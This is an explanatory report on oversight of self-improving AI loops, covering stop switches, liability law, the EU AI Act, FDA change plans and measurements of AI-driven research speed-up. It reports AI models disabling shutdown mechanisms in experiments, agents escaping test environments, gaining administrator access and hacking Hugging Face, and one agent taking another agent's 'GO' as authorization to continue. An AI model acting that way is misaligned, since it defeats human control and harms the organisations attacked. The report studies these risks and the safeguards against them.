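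The support assistant handles about 417 conversations an hour. If staff took them over at ten minutes each and $30 an hour, a false alarm that stopped the assistant for an hour would cost about $2,100. Suppose a serious fault, such as paying refunds to the wrong people, would cost $100,000 in the same hour. Stopping the assistant is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above about 2%. If the chance were only just above that level for every alarm, about 49 in 50 stops would be unnecessary. Staff would soon ignore such alarms, which is a good reason to let software stop the assistant and have a person decide when to restart it.

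Freezing the loop while the assistant keeps answering customers is even less disruptive, since an hour's freeze delays about five accepted changes. The operator can therefore use a very sensitive trigger for the freeze and one that requires stronger evidence for taking the assistant offline. With an automatic trigger, a competitor could shut down the service by sending a burst of fake complaints, though payment records are harder for an outsider to fake.

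Permission to restart a loop needs as much protection as the mechanism that stops it. In the July attack, one agent paused because it doubted that it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the agents' message board, and the first took this as authorization and continued. OpenAI has since begun to set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The approval also has to reach the loop through a channel that its agents can't write to.

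### Whether the system might resist

In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several leading models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, in some cases even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated part of the experiment in 2025 and found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority over the task. Together, the results suggest that much of the behavior comes from pursuing the task, and they provide little evidence of self-preservation. Both were artificial tests of models that are now more than a year old.

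A drive to finish can still make a system hard to stop. The July agents were working on a set of 898 security problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods the longer they worked. They eventually gained full administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI, which could let agents interfere with a shutdown whatever their aim. OpenAI is now training its models to report impossible tasks and stop.

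An improvement loop could work against such training. If the evaluator counts finished tasks, a version that abandons a doubtful task scores nothing, and the gate will tend to select versions that keep going. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to give credit for stopping when that was the right choice.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, regards it as a constitution of sorts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task if they can complete it only by getting around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used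 the draft in training. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that it is meant to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of whether it changes how models behave.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has since argued for controls that would work even if a model ignored its code. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that he wants companies to assume any advanced model could be compromised and to keep its controls outside the model. Someone with the authority must be able to halt a model at any moment, even partway through its work, which Nadella compares to an emergency brake. For the support assistant, this would mean a switch, kept on the same separate account as the monitor, that cuts off the assistant's access to payments and customer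 records.

Stopping an agent mid-task can itself cause damage. If the switch stops the agent after it sends a refund but before it records the payment, the restarted agent may send the money again. If each refund has a unique number, the payment system can prevent this by rejecting any refund whose number it has already processed.

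## Who is responsible for a change nobody approved

If the support assistant invents a $40 cancellation fee, the customers who paid it will want to know who is to blame. A company that requires sign-off can name the person who approved the faulty instruction. In a closed loop, an agent writes the instruction, the gate accepts it, and nobody at the company knows about it until a customer complains.

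Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that in such cases there may be nobody to blame. People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. But the makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning cannot predict its behavior, even in principle, so Matthias thinks it would be wrong to hold them morally responsible or liable. Society must then either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas can't close.

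The number of people involved makes the problem worse. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that none of an AI agent's developers, deployers and users has complete control over it, and that the agent can't be responsible in law because it has no legal personhood. Business ethicists call a similar difficulty in companies the problem of "many hands". In the support assistant's case, a supplier trained the model, an engineer wrote the gate, a manager chose the goal and customers supplied the feedback, and each may have acted reasonably.

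### Blaming whoever started the loop

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies that whoever activates a machine still has control over it. Its example, from an older debate about autonomous weapons, is a commander who activates a weapon that kills the wrong person. The commander could not have known whom the weapon would kill but chose to activate it, and the paper treats that choice as enough for blame.

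This reply works better for improvement loops than for a single weapon, because a loop's operator can foresee harm across many changes. The company can't know which change will be harmful, but if one accepted change in 1,000 hides a serious harm, it can calculate that the loop will almost certainly let one through within a month. Anyone who runs the loop anyway, with no means of detecting or repairing the harm, is exposing customers to a foreseeable risk. An operator who took good precautions and was unlucky is harder to blame, so the reply only partly closes Matthias's responsibility gap.

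Another answer is to assign responsibility in advance. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a commander should accept blame and punishment beforehand for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Maximilian Kiener rejects that version but defends a weaker one, in which people make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes, even after the harm has happened. An owner of the support assistant's loop could promise to explain any harmful change to affected customers and make sure the company repairs the damage. That promise makes sense even if the owner did nothing wrong. But it means little if the owner can't find out what the loop changed or has no budget for refunds.

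### The approver who takes the blame

A company could also close the gap on paper by putting an employee's name on every release. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly, and found that it had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving. Vasquez could have prevented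 the death by watching the road, but was the only party at fault to face criminal charges, despite having the least influence over how the system worked.

An engineer who approves all 28 of the support assistant's weekly releases has even less control. With 875 changes to review in a forty-hour week, the engineer has about two minutes and 45 seconds for each. If one of them contains the invented fee, the company can discipline the engineer and leave the loop unchanged. If the company removed the sign-off, it would at least be honest about who controls the releases. It could instead make the approval meaningful by giving the engineer few enough changes to examine properly and the power to refuse them without being punished for the delay.

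Courts can hold a company liable however it assigns responsibility internally. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Small tribunals don't set binding precedents, but the customers who paid the $40 fee would have a similar argument, and they wouldn't have to identify the agent, gate or engineer behind the mistake.

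### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its most detailed duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely.

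This rule covers the use of a system rather than changes to it, and does not require a person to approve each new version. The Act is stricter about software that identifies people from biometric data, generally requiring two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, a closed loop could in principle be lawful as long as people can still supervise and stop whatever it releases. That is difficult in practice if the system keeps changing, because an overseer who learned the assistant's weaknesses on Monday would be supervising a version sixteen releases newer by Friday.

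A support assistant that answers questions about orders is not normally a high-risk system, but a loop could turn it into one. Suppose an agent finds that customers complain less about large bills if they can pay in instalments, and adds a tool that decides who qualifies. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so the company would then have to meet all the duties of a high-risk provider, even though nobody there had decided to offer credit.

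If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, the Act also requires its provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs become the input for later operations. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such feedback loops arise when a model's outputs change the data it later receives. For example, software that decides who gets a loan receives repayment records only for the people it accepted. If it wrongly rejects everyone from one district, it will never receive evidence that they would have repaid. The provider could break this loop by lending to a small random sample of rejected applicants.

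### Planned changes and substantial modifications

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

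The exception for planned changes makes automatic improvement possible. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them beforehand and assessed them at the start. The provider must also list these changes in the instructions it gives to customers.

Suppose a company sells software that assesses loan applications. Under the plan in the company's original assessment, the software retrains every month on new repayment records, using the same inputs, and a new version goes live only if its error rate stays below 5% for every age group. The company can run that loop for years without a new assessment. But if an agent adds applicants' postcodes as an input, the change falls outside the plan. Because postcodes can stand in for ethnicity, the change could well affect compliance and so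 count as a substantial modification.

It is often unclear whether a change counts as a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act. A working group of companies that adopted the Act early complains, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, that the definition is vague and leaves businesses uncertain. Drift is particularly hard to classify because the definition refers to "a change". If 500 small edits each leave a system compliant but together make it unfair to older applicants, it's unclear which edit was the substantial modification. A provider can avoid this problem by limiting the total change since the last assessment as well as the change in each update.

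A loop that can rewrite any part of its system can't realistically use the exception, because changes must be described before anyone can assess them. Repeating the assessment for every release would not be possible either, at 28 releases a week.

### Which of these duties apply now

Most of the rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those rules were due to start. The table shows the position in early December 2026, using dates from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the law firm VdA for the postponed duties.

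| Duty | Date from which it applies |
|---|---|
| Rules for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the Commission from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it | 2 December 2026, after a postponement for providers |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including oversight, feedback loops and substantial modification | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
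| High-risk duties for systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The company must therefore now tell customers that the support assistant is an AI system. If the assistant started deciding who could pay in instalments, the high-risk duties would begin a year later. A system already on the market when those duties start will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. A loop that changes its system every six hours could lose that exemption without anyone noticing.

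### Compensation without blame

The EU's new Product Liability Directive avoids Matthias's problem because a court doesn't have to find anyone to blame. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Products include software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

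Under the previous directive, from 1985, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that a defect had probably not existed when the product went on sale. That defence would suit the operator of a closed loop, since most of the loop's mistakes come after that point. The new directive removes the defence if the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control, such as a software update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A company that runs its own improvement loop will find it hard to argue that the loop's updates were outside its control.

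The directive also requires courts deciding whether a product is defective to consider the effect of its ability to learn or acquire new features after release. Under a recital, which helps courts interpret the directive, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that results. The directive thus holds the manufacturer responsible for unpredictability, on the reasoning that it chose to sell an unpredictable product, whereas Matthias regarded unpredictability as a reason why nobody could fairly be liable.

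If continuous learning changes a product substantially, the directive treats the changed version as newly placed on the market. A support assistant released in October 2026 would start under the old rules, but if its improvement loop changed it substantially in 2027, the new rules could apply.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. If the assistant deleted a customer's stored photographs, the customer might have a claim under it. Someone who paid the $40 fee would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

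The directive also gives companies a reason to keep good records. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company fails to, the court must presume the product was defective. The company can try to rebut this presumption, but that would be difficult without a record of what the loop changed.

### Approving a range of changes beforehand

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed method for letting software change without approving each version. A company that sells AI software for reading medical scans would normally need new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the company to submit a predetermined change control plan with the product instead. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without asking again. The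 FDA's guidance on AI software, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan have three parts. The support assistant's company could write a similar plan for its own use.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA wants to know | Version for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Exactly which changes the company intends to make | The loop may reword answers and add notes about orders and deliveries. It may not alter refund limits, fees, the handover to staff or its own tests |
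| Modification protocol | How the company will collect data, retrain, test and release, with criteria for passing | Each version must pass on 1,000 tickets that the loop has never seen and do no worse than the version from ninety days earlier |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | What happens if several reworded answers together discourage customers from asking for refunds |

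The guidance allows for both automatic software changes and changes that involve a person. If a new version fails its tests, the company may not release it under the plan. A change to the product's intended use generally requires a new submission, as do most changes to the plan itself. A loop operating under such a plan could therefore improve the software but not expand its own permissions.

This plan would have blocked the $40 fee if software had enforced it. A simple program could reject any edit to a file of approved fees, but it might miss a fee that an agent mentioned in an answer about deliveries. A stricter program could also search each new instruction for sums of money.

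A plan still leaves a lot of human work unless it covers nearly everything the loop does. If 95% of the 875 weekly changes fall within it, reading the other 44 or so is still a full-time job. Widening the plan to cover 99% would leave about nine, but the extra permissions would probably allow the riskier changes. The company could also have the loop discard whatever falls outside the plan, and a person could look through the discarded ideas once a month.

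In the medical model, an agency with no stake in the product examines the plan and can reject it, a safeguard the support assistant would lack. A company that writes, approves and interprets its own plan can loosen the limits whenever they become inconvenient. It could get some of the same protection by having its legal or security staff approve the plan, as long as they don't report to the manager responsible for the loop.

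### Loops inside AI companies

Most product rules depend on someone selling or supplying a system, so they fit poorly with loops that AI companies run only for themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses companies' internal use of their models. It applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the framework must cover risks from the "internal use" of their models. The companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

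The threshold for harm is high. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If a model escapes without injuring anyone or causing harm on that scale, the escape would usually count as a critical safety incident only if the model had deceived the company to get around its controls. The deception would also have to occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A loop that slowly made a company's internal models less honest could stay below the threshold for harm for a long time.

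As amended, New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows the Californian law. It also covers internal use but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law requires a person to approve changes to a model. Both rely mainly on companies to publish and follow their own rules, including any thresholds they have voluntarily set for AI that does AI research.

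The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Pistillo points out that the code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Companies that sign the code must report how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how they intend to develop the model itself over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. An improvement loop that builds new models would have to appear in such a report, provided that the Act covers the model.

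### Whether the research exemption covers internal testing

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. It separately exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The dispute over these exemptions became urgent after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations.

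Pistillo, of Apollo Research, argues that the exemptions are narrower than they look. "Putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for the provider's own use in the EU. Under a recital, once a company builds its own model into a system and puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market. On this reading, a company that uses an internal model as a research agent in the EU can fall under the Act before it sells the model to anyone.

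The scientific exemption may not help such a company much. The Act contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research, but defines neither. Pistillo looks for a definition in EU chemicals law, which treats small laboratory experiments under controlled conditions differently from work on a product or its manufacture. By analogy, training a small model to deceive, in order to study deception, would be scientific, while improving the training methods for a company's next model would be product-oriented. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, since some purely scientific projects are enormous, and considers the distinction an open question.

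If this reading is right, the Act covers only part of a loop in which one model trains the next. The model doing the training would be covered because it is in service, while its successor would be exempt until the company began to use it. If a new version appeared every few hours, each exemption would be very short. But a company outside the EU might avoid the Act by keeping its internal models, and the work they produce, away from anyone in the EU.

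The Commission has so far relied on a different argument. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites an unnamed Commission official from the same report. The official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that it becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that a company has put into service.

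Scannell seems to have the stronger argument here. The Act defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use "for its intended purpose", and nobody intended these agents to attack Hugging Face. The Commission has a more promising argument in the duty to assess risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The code of practice calls for companies to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. That provision is easier to apply to a model that the company later sells than to one it never releases, and OpenAI has quarantined the model mainly responsible for its attack.

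The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that its questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In early December it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can also restrict access to a model. A company that runs such a loop can't be sure which of its models the Act covers until the Commission or a court decides.

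### Records that make someone answerable

However these disputes end, nobody can assign responsibility for a change without knowing what changed and who was in charge. With four records, the support assistant's company could assign responsibility for the invented fee.

| Record | What it contains | What it would settle about the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | The person who answers for the loop, a deputy, and their power to stop it and pay for repairs | Who had to act when the first complaint arrived |
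| Written limits | What the loop may change without approval, and who agreed to this | Whether the loop broke its limits or the limits were too loose |
| Change log | Each change, the evidence for it, its test scores and the version of the gate that accepted it | Which edit introduced the fee, and why it passed |
| Incident report | What happened, who first noticed it, whom they told and what the company did | Whether anyone could have stopped it sooner |

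The AI Act will require something similar for high-risk systems. Their providers must write down the responsibilities of managers and other staff and keep technical documentation for ten years. In most cases they need to keep automatic logs for only six months, which is too short for compensation disputes. Under the Product Liability Directive, a person generally has three years to claim after learning of the damage, its cause and who is liable, and the manufacturer can remain liable for ten years after release.

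Keeping the change log that long takes little space. At 125 accepted changes a day, ten years comes to about 456,000 entries, or about nine gigabytes if each entry takes up 20 kilobytes. The log should be kept in the same separate account as the monitor, and link to the technical lineage and to the record of which version handled each conversation.

The written limits deserve the most human attention because a person can understand them. An owner who can't read 875 changes a week can still read two pages on what the loop may do, and can fairly be held responsible if those pages allow it to invent fees. If the loop breaks the limits, investigators can look at whoever was supposed to enforce them.

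Incident reports should include warnings whose importance became clear only later. One OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages in May. Sharing a report of them might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but in July it would have shown that rebuilding the service was not enough.

The owner's name also has to stay current. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that an agent's owner may die while the agent continues to operate. In a company, the owner is more likely to change jobs and leave the loop running under their name after they have lost access to it. The company can prevent this by making the loop stop automatically unless its owner renews their responsibility every ninety days.

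## How fast a loop that builds new AI models could go

An AI laboratory's loop produces a model that can do AI research, and the laboratory can use that model to develop the next one. If the new model is a better researcher, the next round may take less time. If the support assistant's loop works well, customers get better answers about refunds, but the loop doesn't get faster.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts improvement as recursive only when the results of one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. Greater use of AI in research is not enough to show that this is happening. A recursive loop can still slow down, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

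### A simple model

Suppose that AI agents do all of a laboratory's research and that its hardware stays fixed. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of accumulated research effort, meaning all the research anyone has done so far. The time each doubling takes then follows in four steps:

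1. For efficiency to double once, accumulated effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. The next doubling requires the same growth factor but starts from a total that is already 2^(1/r) times larger. It therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research.
3. The hardware now runs twice as many researchers, so they get through that research twice as fast.
4. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the last one.

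The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Second doubling | Ten doublings (a gain of about 1,000 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 4.2 months | About 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 months | About 511 years |

The same automated laboratory could make its software a thousand times more efficient in under two years or need centuries to do it, depending on r, which nobody has measured well. With r = 2, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within 21 months, which is impossible because software efficiency must have some limit. The model is a guide to the first few doublings at most.

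It also assumes that r stays constant, that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work in the same time, and that nothing has to wait for a person. The most doubtful assumption is that a fixed stock of hardware can support any amount of research. AI researchers need computing power to run experiments as well as to think.

### Measuring the strength of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists first released in July, use a more realistic version of this model. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without any growth in human staff or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if three quantities multiply to more than one:

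- how much algorithms improve when research effort increases, which plays the part of r
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They put the third at about 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rise with training compute. The second then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise the productivity of Anthropic's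 research by at least that much.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. At 9%, the three quantities multiply to about 0.6, so if staff and hardware stopped growing, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the one before.

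This result is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold, with nothing else changed, would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, and the same 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing faster than the paper assumes, each unit of effort is achieving less, which would raise the threshold.

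The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that recent models probably add more per point than early ones did, so the average could be below the threshold even if the latest models have passed it. In a separate note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It does not show that the loop is safely below the threshold.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

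Much of the disagreement about speed concerns what happens when a laboratory has far more researchers but no more chips. Research can go much faster if extra thought can make up for fewer experiments, for example by predicting which ones will fail. But if every idea needs a large experiment, the researchers will spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, a plentiful input can largely replace a scarce one, but if it is below one, the scarce input limits total output however much there is of the other. The next table compares an elasticity of 2 with one of 0.5, using a standard formula in which researchers and computing power matter equally at the start.

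| AI researchers, with computing power fixed | Pace of research if the elasticity is 2 | Pace of research if the elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 4.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times as many | 30 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times as many | 266 times | Just under 2 times |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing power from how four leading AI companies divided their spending between the two as prices changed. When they counted all the computing power available for research, the elasticity came out well above one, which would allow an intelligence explosion from software improvements alone. When they instead counted how many experiments close to the size of the best current models that computing power could run, the elasticity came out close to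 zero, which almost rules one out.

Which answer is right depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Some evidence suggests they often don't. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which algorithmic progress in the first stage of training was 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. A laboratory that tested only on small models would miss many of the best ideas. But companies may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models, and might find other methods if they had to.

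Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the July paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It suggests that a company could settle the question by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

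The most detailed outside evidence from a working laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

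METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It included models that Anthropic had never released, which METR dated by when most employees could start using them. Including these models matters because an unreleased model can already be helping to build its successor. METR compared the rate of improvement from March 2024 to October 2025 with the rate since then.

| What METR estimated | Result |
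|---|---|
| Rate for Anthropic's models, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other assumptions about the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Rate when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Changing the assumed distribution produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The wider range therefore better reflects how much the benchmarks can show.

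METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Faster progress could also have come from something other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. That figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress would still have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI.

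Employees gave a much higher figure in an informal poll, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It doesn't contradict the main finding, because if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only about twice as fast. One researcher described trying far more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to set up, but testing those ideas still requires waiting for training runs.

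People still steer the agents' research, so none of this describes a closed loop. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though staff saw early signs that this could change soon.

### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic says these details could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions and mark where they relied on evidence it couldn't show.

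That motive is reasonable because publishing methods for faster AI research would worsen a race between laboratories. But withholding the details prevents outsiders from judging the 80% figure, which matters most for determining whether the loop is reinforcing itself. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

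In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave more detail, with a central estimate just below two and a caveat that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

### One jump or a growing acceleration

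If a company's pace of progress doubled once and then stayed constant, the company would make as much progress in three years as it used to make in six. If the pace doubled again in the second and third years, it would make fourteen years' worth.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, gives a reason to expect the single jump. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which were trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic was late to get the same benefit from reasoning models. If AI assistance had caused a second such speedup, one might expect the leading models to be improving at four times the original rate,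 but they aren't.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first part of this account. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. METR's opinion that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025 also fits this account. Ruling out training compute as a cause doesn't refute the argument, because a company can change how it trains a model without using more computing power.

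The unreleased models are the best evidence that a single jump in ability can't alone explain the faster pace, though they don't show what caused it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that they make it much harder to argue, as one could from public models alone, that Claude Mythos was a one-time leap and the pace was otherwise unchanged. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a leap at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. If so, the lasting speed-up was smaller than METR's main estimate.

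In 2027, Anthropic's rate of progress should stay about the same if the company only caught up on reasoning models. If better models are making research faster, the rate should rise again without a matching rise in staff or computing power.

### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed that to more computing power and organisational investment. In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu said that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's gains, which seems to contradict the company's earlier account.

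These statements are easier to reconcile than they look because people use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things, a practice the note for METR criticizes. Some mean any feedback from AI into its own development, and others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate or to run without people. Kavukcuoglu described AI that helps scientists, which is feedback in the weaker sense.

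AI can also be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. If improvements become harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more effort just to maintain its pace, and AI may be supplying the extra effort. The steady index would then mean that AI was making up for diminishing returns, and that progress would have been slower without it.

The October report is still the strongest evidence that heavy use of AI does not automatically double a laboratory's pace. But Google DeepMind and Anthropic use different indexes, and no outside group has examined both companies with the same method. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers may describe a typical laboratory better than its figure of 1.9 for Anthropic.

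### The slowest remaining step

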